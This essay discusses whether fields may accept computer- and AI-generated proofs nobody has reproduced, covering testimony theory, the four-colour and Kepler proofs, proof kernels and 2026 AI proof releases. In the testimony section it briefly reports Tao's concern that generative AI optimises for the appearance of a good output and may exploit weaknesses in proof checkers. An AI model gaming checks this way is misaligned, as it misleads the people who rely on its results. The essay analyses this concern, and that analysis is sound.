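# Accepting machine-generated research results without human reproduction

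## What it means to accept a result nobody has reproduced

A machine-generated result is a proof, prediction, analysis or argument whose content came from a computer program or an AI system. Mathematicians have had to decide how to treat such results since 1976, when a computer carried out a part of the four-colour theorem's proof that was too long to do by hand. Other sciences now face the same decision about predictions and analyses that software produces in large numbers. Often nobody has worked through the steps behind a result, and sometimes nobody could. What evidence of reliability, if any, would then entitle a field to treat the result as known?

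The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had proved it, and he released some seventeen million lines of computer code as the proof. The next day two organisations that support the software involved, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Number theorists have many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and they would like to drop that assumption. Hadari and Koberda (2026) argue in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that once the code was certified, mathematicians could give a public account of their grounds for accepting the theorem, but still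 had to do further mathematics to explain why the argument works.

The code is a formal proof, written in a formal language, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. Mathematicians write and check such proofs in software called a proof assistant, and this proof uses one called Lean. Claude is a learned system, which means its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules its designers wrote. The designers cannot tell from its design why it produced one line of argument rather than another.

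### Truth, justification, acceptance and understanding

People who call a result "established" may mean that it is true, or that a particular person is justified in believing it, given the grounds that person has. They may also mean that a field accepts it, so that its members build on it without rechecking it, or that somebody understands why it holds and how it connects with the rest of the subject.

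Often a result is true, accepted by its field, or justifiably believed by someone, but not all three. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a public database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which contains dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. Tao thinks many of them are likely to be correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for them, and several of the people who submitted them say they are unqualified to do so. Those proofs may well be correct even though nobody has accepted them. Accepted results can also be false. Greiffenhagen, drawing on 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals, reports that mathematicians know their published literature contains many mistakes. And a mathematician who has carefully checked her own proof is justified in believing the theorem before her field has heard of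 it.

Understanding is the disputed part of acceptance. Tao describes solving a problem as a series of stages: someone generates a proof, verifies it and explains it, then the community digests and accepts it, and finally it becomes part of the standard theory. On this account, acceptance is a slow, human process that authors cannot speed up on their own with better tools. A certified proof that nobody can explain has therefore not reached acceptance. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further, arguing that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value.

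A number theorist who has proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X" needs only the truth of the hypothesis to conclude X. Understanding a proof of the hypothesis would help her find her next theorem, but she doesn't need that understanding to use the hypothesis. So accepting a result, in the narrow sense of building on it without rechecking it, does not logically require that anyone understand it.

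In practice, though, people have usually accepted results by coming to understand them. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, compare two releases by the AI company OpenAI. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians posted a shortened version that they had checked themselves, and the result became part of the literature within weeks. In August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean proof that had no unproved steps. Four weeks later mathematicians were still disputing one of them, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes. Kallel and El Louadi think the difference is structural and will recur. One disputed result out of ten is weak evidence for a general law, but it shows that a machine-checked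 proof is not enough by itself to secure acceptance.

### Re-deriving, checking and rerunning

"Reproducing" a result is ambiguous too. A person can re-derive the result without the original argument, check each step of an argument someone else has supplied, or rerun the program to see whether it gives the same output. Only re-deriving and checking count as human reproduction, because in both a person works through the steps.

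Rerunning, checking and re-deriving also catch different mistakes. Rerunning will expose a hardware fault or a result that depended on chance, but a flaw in the program's design will recur every time. Checking exposes invalid steps, although a checker who follows the author's reasoning can make the same mistakes. Re-deriving the result avoids that problem but may take as much work as the original. According to Greiffenhagen, a reader can in principle replicate a mathematical paper simply by reading it, but even then it is surprisingly difficult to decide whether an argument constitutes a proof.

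When nobody can follow a machine's working, how much that matters depends on what the machine produces. Duede and Davey discuss a search for large cap sets in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to zero when added digit by digit, discarding multiples of three. Researchers had a language model write programs that built such sets, kept the best programs and fed them back to the model. For n = 8, this process found a cap set of 512 strings, beating the previous record of 496. Nobody can say in detail how the model arrived at it, but this did no harm because mathematicians could check the 512 strings themselves.

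Duede and Davey compare this with an imaginary case. Someone trains a neural network to recognise whether a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) can be coloured with four colours so that joined points always differ. The network makes no mistakes on its test examples, then classifies all 1,834 graphs on which the four-colour theorem depends as colourable. The mathematician has a list of answers and the network's good record, but no argument to check. Duede and Davey accept that this gives strong inductive grounds for the theorem, like those for trusting a good instrument, but deny that it gives the grounds a proof gives. Their remedy is to have the opaque system output a full proof and to check it with a program whose workings people understand. They argue that a mathematician can then know the theorem even if the proof is too long for anyone to read, drawing on Tyler Burge's account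 of computer proof.

### What scientists already take on trust

A rule that nobody may use a result before reproducing it would shut down most of science. The philosopher John Hardwig made this argument in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), long before the question involved learned systems. He argues that if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a proposition, B can rationally believe it too, even if B lacks A's evidence, could not gather it, and would not understand it. This applies to experts as well as laymen. Hardwig observes that scientists do not repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it looks fishy.

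Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. It reported measurements of charmed particles, which are short-lived, made with a bubble chamber at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to him. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places analysed it, measuring some 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 they needed. One group spent roughly 60 person-years on about a third of the analysis. Many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require.

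Hardwig thinks it absurd to say that nobody knows what the paper reports, which leaves him with two options. Either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it, though no single member does. He finds the second option more palatable because it preserves the old idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it.

A proof by Claude may not fit this pattern, because Hardwig's account requires a chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence. B's reasons for believing that A has evidence, he says, are not evidence for the proposition, and the case for it gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence. In the physics paper, at least one author had each piece of the evidence. With a seventeen-million-line proof, there may be long stretches that no human has ever read. If so, no one fills A's role in vicarious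 knowledge, unless the machine can (whether a program can give testimony at all is a separate dispute), and a community of people does not jointly possess the evidence either.

The contrast is one of degree, however. Bugg's colleagues used computers to pick out the 47 events from their measurements, and presumably none of them redid those calculations by hand. Physicists were therefore already relying on machines for some steps of the argument in 1983. Machines now carry out more of the steps, and those steps may come from a learned system.

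### Two views of testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which someone comes to believe something because a source says it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides theories of testimony into two main camps, with some hybrids. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the source reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on somebody's word. Anti-reductionists, who trace theirs to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what a source says unless there is an undefeated reason to doubt it. The entry lists Hardwig among the anti-reductionists.

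Reductionists and anti-reductionists each face a difficult case. A visitor in an unfamiliar city asks a passer-by the way to the hotel and believes the answer. Most people would call that reasonable, even though the visitor knows almost nothing about the passer-by's reliability, which is a problem for reductionists. Against anti-reductionists, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still be odd, because the finder doesn't know what aliens use such notebooks for or how often they write the truth.

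A reductionist would want to know a machine's track record, meaning how often its past outputs of the same kind proved right when someone checked them. The general honesty of human beings is no evidence that a new model is reliable, and success at school exercises is weak evidence that it can solve research problems. The hard part is getting a record that isn't hearsay. Tao complains that most public evidence about AI in mathematics suffers from reporting bias, because people announce successes, keep failures quiet and often don't disclose the number of attempts. A developer's own account of its model's record is just more testimony. Tao cites one better-controlled test, the second round of a project called First Proof, in which experts refereed the answers of four AI systems to ten research problems whose solutions nobody had posted online. At least one system produced a passable solution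 to seven of the ten problems. That is impressive, but it falls far short of a record that would justify accepting the next solution unread.

An anti-reductionist would seem to ask for less, only that there be no reason for doubt. But Reid based this default trust on a human disposition to tell the truth, and it is unclear that a learned system has one, so its output may be closer to the notebook than to the passer-by. There is also a standing reason for doubt, because generative AI, according to Tao, optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory output and not for the property that the output should indicate. Anyone who believes this has grounds to hesitate over any unchecked proof from such a system, and the obvious way to remove those grounds is to produce the track record that the reductionist wanted. The reductionist and the anti-reductionist therefore ask for much the same thing before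 accepting a learned system's raw output. They still disagree over a proof assistant, whose rules people wrote and can inspect. An anti-reductionist might trust one by default, but a reductionist will want to see its track record.

### How likely an accepted result is to be true

Some of this is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a field accepts every claim that passes a certain check. Let p be the share of submitted claims that are true, s the share of true claims that pass, and f the share of false claims that pass. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an accepted claim is true:

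p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The numerator is the number of true claims that pass, and the denominator is the number of all claims that pass. For illustration, if p = 0.1, s = 0.95 and f = 0.01, then of 1,000 submitted claims, 100 are true and 95 of those pass, while 900 are false and 9 of those pass. So 95 of the 104 accepted claims are true, or about 91%. If the check passed false claims a hundredth as often, with f = 0.0001, an average of 0.09 false claims would pass, and the share of accepted claims that are true would rise to about 99.9%.

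The gap between 91% and 99.9% matters more than it seems to, because people build on accepted results. If an argument relies on ten accepted claims whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 40% under the looser check and about 99% under the stricter one. The value of s matters much less. If the looser check rejected half of the true claims it now passes, the 91% would fall only to 84%. The value of p matters a good deal when f is large. If machines made claims so easy to generate that only one submission in a hundred was true, the 91% would drop to 49%, while the 99.9% would drop only to 99%. A field that expects a large number of machine-generated claims should therefore worry most about f.

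One way to lower f is to check more than once. According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians will not rely on an unchecked result until several experts say they have checked the proof, and this is sensible because different experts check in different ways. If two independent checks each pass one false claim in a hundred, together they will pass one in ten thousand, which is the step from the looser regime to the stricter one. Running the same program twice brings no such gain, because it will very probably pass the same false claims again.

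Formal proof probably makes the part of f that comes from invalid steps tiny. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) points out that a false claim can still pass, because a proof assistant will certify a flawless proof of a subtly different theorem. Somebody has to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant, and Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can fully take over this job. Comparing the formal statement with the original question mechanically would require a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. In OpenAI's August release, Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proof and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements for people to read, but the statements contained 218 custom definitions, each of which a reader would have to compare with its standard meaning. The value of f for the whole procedure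 is therefore limited by how accurate that reading is.

The value of f also depends on who or what produced the submissions. Tao expects generative AI to be unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing it is meant to measure. If so, a system trained to get proofs past a checker may find weaknesses that no honest human author ran into, and a value of f estimated from human submissions will be too low for machine submissions.

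## The four-colour theorem and the first proof no one could survey

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while colouring a map of the counties of England, that four colours were enough, and he asked whether the same was true of every map. The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough for any map in which each country is in one piece. Two countries need different colours if they share a stretch of border, but not if they touch only at a point. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. Theirs was the first unsurveyable proof of a famous theorem, meaning that a human mathematician could not read and check it from beginning to end.

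Human checking had already failed on this problem. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a gap in it. Appel and Haken's proof is in effect a very long repair of Kempe's.

### An unavoidable set of reducible configurations

Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible, so that any map with fewer countries needs at most four. He could assume that no more than three countries meet at any point. He then tried to derive a contradiction by showing that such a map must contain an arrangement of countries that it cannot contain if it is the smallest map needing five colours.

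A configuration is a group of adjoining countries. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them, and a configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, no such smallest map exists and the theorem follows. Kempe's set consisted of a country with two neighbours, one with three, one with four and one with five. The set is unavoidable and the first three members are reducible, but his argument about the country with five neighbours was wrong.

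The unavoidability comes from counting. For a map with F countries (including the region outside), E borders and N points where three borders meet, Euler's formula gives N − E + F = 2. Every border has two ends, so 3N = 2E, and combining the two equations gives 6F − 2E = 12. If each country with k neighbours has a charge of 6 − k, the total charge is 6F − 2E, because adding up k over all the countries counts every border twice. The total is therefore 12, so at least one country has a positive charge, which means it has five neighbours or fewer.

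Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician, turned this into a general method called discharging. Charge moves between neighbouring countries by fixed rules, which leaves the total at 12, so some country must end up with positive charge. A list of every arrangement in which that can happen is called an unavoidable set. In their account of the proof, Appel and Haken give a simple example for maps in which every country has at least five neighbours. Each pentagon (a country with five neighbours) gives a fifth of a unit to every adjacent country that has at least seven neighbours.

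- A pentagon starts with a charge of 1 and stays positive only if it adjoins another pentagon or a hexagon.
- A hexagon starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A heptagon starts at −1, so it needs contributions from at least six pentagons to become positive, and if six of its seven neighbours are pentagons, two of those must be adjacent.
- An octagon starts at −2 and can gain at most 8/5, and larger countries fall further short.

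Every such map therefore contains either two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Neither pair is reducible, so Appel and Haken needed far more complicated rules.

Reducibility is proved by checking cases. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains it with a configuration that George Birkhoff studied in 1913, four pentagons surrounded by a ring of six countries. Removing the pentagons from a smallest map that needs five colours leaves a smaller map that can be coloured with four. There are essentially 31 ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of them extend directly to the pentagons. For the other fifteen, Kempe's method of swapping two colours along a chain of countries leads to a colouring that does extend. Every colouring of the ring therefore leads to a four-colouring of the whole map, so the configuration is reducible.

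A person can work through 31 cases, but a ring of fourteen countries has 199,291 colourings. Fourteen is the largest ring size that Appel and Haken needed, according to the abstract of their 1977 paper in Celebratio Mathematica, an online archive. They report 1,482 configurations in the final proof and 1,200 hours of computing time on three machines. Duede and Davey use 1,834 configurations in their imaginary case, and *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) gives 1,476. Appel and Haken removed configurations from the set as they found ones they could do without, which presumably explains the differences.

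### What people checked, and where the errors were

The computer tested the configurations for reducibility, while Appel and Haken did the discharging by hand, examining some 10,000 neighbourhoods. The final discharging procedure had 487 rules by Wilson's count. They had been developing a program to do the discharging since 1972, and by 1975 it was combining the tricks they had programmed into it into strategies that were often cleverer than their own. But improving it further would have meant rebuilding it, so they went on by hand instead.

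If the program and the machine worked correctly, any configuration that passed the reducibility test was reducible, but one that failed might still be reducible. Appel and Haken therefore gave each configuration at most ninety minutes on one computer, or thirty on a faster one, and replaced any that took longer. The time limit caused the test to miss more reducible configurations but did not increase the risk of wrongly accepting one.

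An episode from 1971 shows why that proviso about the program and the machine matters. Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed a computer centre at Brookhaven, had shown that the theorem would follow if one configuration passed the simplest test of reducibility. Heesch recognised it as one on his list of configurations that had passed. Shimamoto still asked for it to be tested again, and rumours of a solution spread while the computer ran. The run took 26 hours, and the configuration failed the test.

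Nobody could have verified the computer's results by reading the output. Appel and Haken estimated that one of the harder configurations would take a person about five years of 40-hour weeks to check. The referees for the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* checked the discharging from Appel and Haken's full notes and ran an independent program to check the reducibility. According to *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001), Frank Allaire, who had been close behind Appel and Haken, had a separate computer proof by late 1977.

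The part that people could read caused more trouble. Appel and Haken's children helped check it before submission, and Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of working and found mistakes. *the four color theorem* (2009), a blog post, mentions other errors in the proof that had to be fixed after publication. The best known was in the discharging, which people had done and checked by hand. Ulrich Schmidt found it in 1981 after checking about 40% of that part for a thesis at Aachen, and Appel and Haken corrected it in a book-length version of the proof in 1989.

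### The proofs of 1997 and 2005

Some people accepted the theorem at once. According to a talk on the website Theorem of the Day, a geography teacher presented it as fact two months after the proof. Mathematicians were slower to accept it. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) write in *The Four-Colour Theorem* that doubt lingered because nobody could verify the computer's part of the proof by hand and, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the human part, which was extraordinarily complicated. They thought the first problem might be a necessary evil and found the second more disturbing. In 1993 they tried to read the proof, soon gave up, and spent a year making their own.

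Their proof follows the same plan, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. The hardest cases of unavoidability take about 13,000 lines. A person could check any one line but hardly all of them, so Robertson and colleagues wrote them in a form that a computer could check in about twenty minutes. The reducibility test took about three hours on a workstation, and they released all the programs and data so that others could repeat the work or write their own versions. They gave the computer more of the proof to make it more trustworthy, because having people check thousands of tedious cases had been less reliable.

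They also noticed a small difficulty, that the file from which the computer read the configurations might differ from the drawings readers saw in an appendix. They treated the file as the definition and the drawings only as illustrations, and had the program confirm the one property that readers would otherwise have checked from the drawings.

The programs could still contain mistakes that rerunning them would not expose. In *Formal Proof*, Georges Gonthier calls programmer error the most common cause of so-called computer error. In 2000 he and his collaborators used Coq, a proof assistant, to prove that part of the 1997 code met its specification. The specification itself could still be wrong, and the only way they saw to settle that was to formalise the entire proof, text and programs together. They finished in 2005.

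To check reducibility, for example, they wrote a procedure that tests a configuration and proved once that whenever it returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq then ran the procedure on each of the 633 configurations. Testing a configuration with a ring of fourteen, of which there are 137, involves about 20 million cases, but because of the proof nobody has to take the program's design on trust. The formalisation also dealt with a step that Robertson and colleagues had left out as "folklore", meaning that specialists knew it but nobody had published the lengthy proof.

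A sceptic still has to read the definitions behind the theorem's statement. Gonthier first proved the theorem for an abstract structure called a hypermap, and that statement depended on about 5,000 lines of definitions. He then proved a version about regions of the plane, whose statement depends on about 40 lines of topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. Someone who reads those lines and trusts Coq has no further reason to doubt the theorem. Toft and Jensen note in *Problem 2.1* that a computer still does the checking, but with software that can check mathematics in general and was not tailored to this problem.

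Steinberger later gave another proof, using 2,822 configurations that all pass the simplest kind of reducibility test. His set is more than four times the size of the 1997 one, but the program that tests it can be simpler. All these proofs follow Heesch's outline, so they would all fail if the outline were wrong. That risk is small because the outline is short enough for anyone to check.

Although the theorem had been accepted, it remained hard to understand. Thomas, who had helped to produce the 1997 proof, later wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

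### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could accept the theorem only by changing what they meant by "proof". He was challenging the traditional view that mathematical knowledge is a priori, or justified without relying on experience. *The four-color theorem and its consequences for the philosophy of mathematics* (Bondecka-Krzykowska, 2004) describes the account of proof he started from.

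1. A mathematical proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable. It persuades a rational reader, mathematicians can check all of it, and someone could write it out in a formal language.
2. No mathematician has surveyed the reducibility part of Appel and Haken's proof, and none could.
3. Mathematicians therefore accept that part because a computer ran a program and reported success.
4. Their grounds for believing the report are grounds for thinking the machine and the program reliable, and those grounds are empirical.
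5. So they know the theorem empirically, through what amounts to a well-designed experiment.

Tymoczko argued that the proof has a gap, which an experiment fills. He did not claim that the theorem is doubtful, and he granted that the proof convinces people. In 1979 nobody had a formal proof, and mathematicians merely assumed that one existed. Gonthier has since supplied one, but it is no more surveyable than the original proof, so Tymoczko's argument still stands.

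He supported it with a story about Martians whose mathematicians defer to a genius called Simon. When Simon says he has verified a lemma, they accept it, and "Simon says" becomes a step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought appeals to computers were much the same. Bondecka-Krzykowska disagrees, because people can inspect a program, run it on several machines, or write a different program for the same problem and compare the answers. Those are good reasons to trust a computer more than Simon, whose methods nobody can examine. But running machines and comparing results are ways of gathering empirical evidence, and Tymoczko could accept that this evidence is strong without giving up step 5.

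Another of his examples is less persuasive because it depends on how improbable the result is and shows very little about computers. Suppose a supercomputer reported a proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is inconsistent, and the proof was too long for anyone to follow. Most mathematicians would suspect the machine, but they would suspect a human author too, because the claim is so unlikely to begin with. In the earlier calculation p would be tiny, and a claim like that can pass a very good check and still be more likely false than true.

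Bondecka-Krzykowska's preferred definition of "a priori" avoids Tymoczko's question, which was how people know the theorem. She distinguishes two senses of the term: true in all possible worlds, and knowable without experience of the physical world. She prefers the first for mathematics, and in that sense the theorem is a priori regardless of how it was proved. She objects that the second would make the primality of a small number a priori and that of a huge one a posteriori, since only a computer can check the huge one. But this is not a problem if "a priori" describes a person's grounds for believing a fact rather than the fact itself. Someone who works out a sum and someone who reads the answer off a calculator know the same fact in different ways.

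### Do ordinary proofs pass the same test?

Step 2 may draw too sharp a line. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Students can't follow many proofs that their teachers can, and nobody rejects those proofs for that reason. Teller's point holds for long proofs in general, but no reader will spend five years reading through a single configuration.

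Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, challenged the step from 4 to 5. They argued that if Tymoczko's reasoning works, it makes much of traditional mathematics empirical as well. Someone who does a long multiplication on paper relies on the ink not changing, on copying figures correctly and on staying focused, and her grounds for relying on these things come from experience. Proofs that involve calculation therefore had an empirical element long before computers. A referee who accepts a fifty-page proof also relies on his memory of page 3 when he reaches page 47.

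Detlefsen and Luker keep Tymoczko's standard and find that ordinary proofs fail it too. Their argument removes the novelty from the 1976 proof, but also makes the view that mathematics is a priori harder to defend.

The word "experiment" is open to question as well. Secco and Pereira (2017) discuss how the dispute took up Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and they think this distinction dissolves some of the supposed problems. When a well-run experiment gives a surprising reading, physicists may have learned something about nature. But if a program that has always returned "reducible" for a configuration returns something else, people conclude that the machine malfunctioned, because a calculation has only one correct result. The run is a physical event, and we judge from experience whether it went well, but the run doesn't measure anything.

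### Finding a proof and checking one

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord responded to Tymoczko in 2007, after Gonthier's formal proof had appeared. They distinguish searching for a proof from checking one. A search program can be huge, badly written or full of guesswork without doing harm, as long as it outputs a proof that a separate program can check. The checker can be small, simple and the same for every theorem. So people were wrong to think that computer proofs must depend on large amounts of custom-written software.

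This applies to Gonthier's proof but not to the 1976 proof, whose reducibility programs were custom-written and had to be trusted or replaced. Arkoudas and Bringsjord conclude that the justification provided by a proof like Gonthier's is not fundamentally different from that of a surveyable proof, and can be a priori. The checker follows rules that a person could also follow, given unlimited time, paper and patience.

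No one has the patience to do the checker's work by hand, so mathematicians believe the theorem because a computer ran the checker, and they have empirical grounds for thinking it ran properly. Gonthier says that people can establish the checker's validity empirically, since it runs on many inputs. Separating search from checking greatly reduces how much mathematicians have to trust, but it doesn't by itself show that their trust is anything other than empirical.

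### Burge on programs and other minds

Tyler Burge offers a reason why it might be. In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), he extends his earlier account of testimony to computers. The account centres on entitlement, his term for being justified in relying on a source without being able to state the justification. The referee on page 47 is entitled to rely on his memory of page 3 without first gathering evidence that his memory is good, and the proof has no premise about his memory. Burge thinks that people are entitled to rely on each other in a similar way. An intelligible claim presented as true is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources tend towards truth, so a hearer may accept the claim unless there is a stronger reason not to. He argues that the same can hold for what a computer reports.

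But a mathematician has to see the computer's output, which is an experience. Wong, drawing on Burge, answers that experience can enable someone to gain a justification without being part of it. Someone reading a proof relies on eyesight, for example, even though none of the proof's premises are about eyes. Wong thinks Tymoczko makes the same mistake as Detlefsen and Luker, which is to treat any dependence on experience as part of the justification. On his view, the computer proof provides an a priori justification, and the mathematician gains access to it through her experience of the computer.

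Many philosophers do not accept this. Arkoudas and Bringsjord call Burge's view of testimony implausible on its face, and most of their colleagues hold that knowledge from testimony is a posteriori. A second objection is that entitlement lapses when there is good reason to distrust the source, and everyone knows that programs have bugs. A mathematician who dispels that doubt by testing the program seems to be relying on empirical evidence again. Burge's defender can reply that removing a doubt is different from providing grounds for belief, just as a referee who rereads a page because he slept badly does not make the theorem rest on facts about his sleep. That reply is more convincing for an occasional worry than for a program that no one would trust until it had passed its tests.

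The argument does not cover every program. As Duede and Davey read it, Appel and Haken could know the theorem a priori because their program automated a form of reasoning that mathematicians already used. Without that condition, it is hard to see why anyone should treat the output as coming from a rational source. The reducibility program meets the condition. It coloured a ring, tried to extend the colouring inwards and swapped colours along chains when that failed, as Birkhoff had done for his 31 cases, but many thousands of times over. Coq also meets it, since it applies stated rules one step at a time. Duede and Davey's imaginary neural network does not meet it. The discharging program that surprised Appel and Haken in 1975 is harder to classify, but they had written it so that they could easily check its output by hand, and nobody had to rely on how it chose its strategies.

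## The Kepler conjecture and the small proof checker

The Kepler conjecture is another famous theorem whose proof depends on a computer. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. This arrangement, the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the claim in 1998. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes their proof as consisting of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code.

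*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version of the argument with the same general outline. Every ball has a radius of 1, so two balls touch when their centres are 2 apart. Each neighbour of a chosen ball gets a score of 1 if it touches that ball, falling steadily to 0 if their centres are 2.52 apart. In the face-centred cubic packing, each ball touches twelve others and the rest are too far away to count, so the total is exactly 12. If a denser packing existed, it would be possible for a ball's neighbours to score more than 12 in total. The proof rules this out by representing every possible arrangement of neighbours as a graph, using a computer to list all the graphs that could arise, and showing that in each case the distances and angles would have to satisfy contradictory conditions.

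### What the referees could check

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it. Hales and colleagues quote the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias's account of the review, which says the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case". They also became convinced that the strategy was sound and led to calculations of a manageable size, but they had no reliable way to check every step of a proof of this kind. The *Annals* published a version in 2005 and another journal published the full proof in 2006, still without complete certification from the referees.

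Spot checks can give strong evidence for a proof without coming close to certifying it. If referees check 300 assertions at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that at most 1% of all the assertions are faulty. In a proof with 5,000 assertions, 50 could still be faulty, and a single faulty one may be enough to invalidate the proof.

### A kernel of a few hundred lines

In January 2003, Hales announced a project to formalise the whole proof, which he called Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He and his collaborators finished it in August 2014, and the published account has 22 authors. They used two proof assistants, HOL Light for most of the work and Isabelle for the list of graphs.

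A proof assistant has a large part that builds proofs and a small part, the kernel, that checks them. The large part includes search procedures and shortcuts for common arguments. Only the kernel can produce a theorem. In HOL Light, the kernel has three axioms and ten rules of inference. One rule takes the theorems that p equals q and that p holds, and returns the theorem that q holds. When a user asks for a complicated step, the large part breaks it into applications of these rules and passes them to the kernel one at a time. If the large part makes a mistake, the kernel rejects a step and the user gets an error message instead of a theorem. HOL Light's programming language enforces this division by treating "theorem" as a type of data that only the kernel can create.

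The kernel of HOL Light, which checks each step of a proof, is only a few hundred lines long, and specialists have reviewed it repeatedly. Nobody has to take the much larger proof on trust, because the kernel checks it.

A related standard, the de Bruijn criterion, is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who designed one of the first systems for checking proofs by computer. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it can write out a complete proof for a separate program to check, and that program is small enough for a sceptic to inspect. The sceptic then doesn't have to trust the proof assistant, and could even write the checker herself. The Flyspeck team did something like this for the text of the proof, leaving the three bodies of calculation as assumptions. They recorded every basic step and replayed the steps in HOL Zero, a different proof assistant. Running the original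 scripts takes about five hours on an ordinary processor, but replaying the steps takes about forty minutes because the computer no longer has to search for them.

### What Flyspeck checked in their place

Flyspeck checked both the text and the calculations. The part that needed the most computation was a set of several hundred inequalities about distances and angles. Each inequality has to hold at every point of a region, so testing it at many points would not prove it. The formal proof instead used interval arithmetic, which computes bounds on a quantity over a whole range of inputs.

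For example, to show that x − arctan x is positive for all x between 1 and 2, one can note that arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11 there. This only puts the difference between −0.11 and 1.22, a range that includes negative values. A better method, which uses the rate at which the expression changes, puts it between 0.108 and 0.927, so it is positive throughout. In the Kepler proof, where even this method was too imprecise, an ordinary, untrusted program looked for a way to split the region into pieces small enough for the method to work, and HOL Light then verified the result. Verifying the more than 23,000 pieces took about 5,000 processor-hours.

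Another part of the proof shows that certain systems of inequalities have no solution. Hales and colleagues illustrate it with a small system that includes these three:

- x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15
- x + y ≤ 6
- x ≥ 5

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts the third inequality. Finding the right multipliers can be hard when there are many inequalities, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The Flyspeck team let outside software find the multipliers and had HOL Light do the arithmetic. HOL Light could check all 43,078 such systems of inequalities in about fifteen hours.

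For the list of graphs, they rewrote the original Java program in Isabelle and proved that the new version could not miss any relevant graph. It could include irrelevant graphs, but these only made more work for the later steps.

The formalisation revealed hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the text, in what Hales called the main estimate, and he and others published a correction in 2010. The Java program also had a bug. It did no harm in 1998 because the original run never reached the faulty code, but it later caused two graphs to be missing from a draft of the revised proof. The theorem still held, so the referees had been right to be nearly certain of it while declining to certify the proof they were given. Strictly speaking, nobody has certified that original proof, because Flyspeck formalised the revised version.

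### What a sceptic must still trust

Someone who accepts the Kepler conjecture because a kernel approved the proof is still relying on several things:

- The axioms have to be consistent, because from contradictory axioms the kernel could prove anything. HOL Light assumes that there is an infinite set, that functions are equal if they agree on every input, and the axiom of choice. A reader also has to make sure that nobody has added further axioms.
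- The kernel's code has to apply the rules correctly. Its small size helps, and people have formally verified much of HOL Light's kernel. Two checkers for Lean come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof, according to a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kernels can still have bugs, as a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture made clear.
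- The compiler has to translate the kernel faithfully into instructions for the machine.
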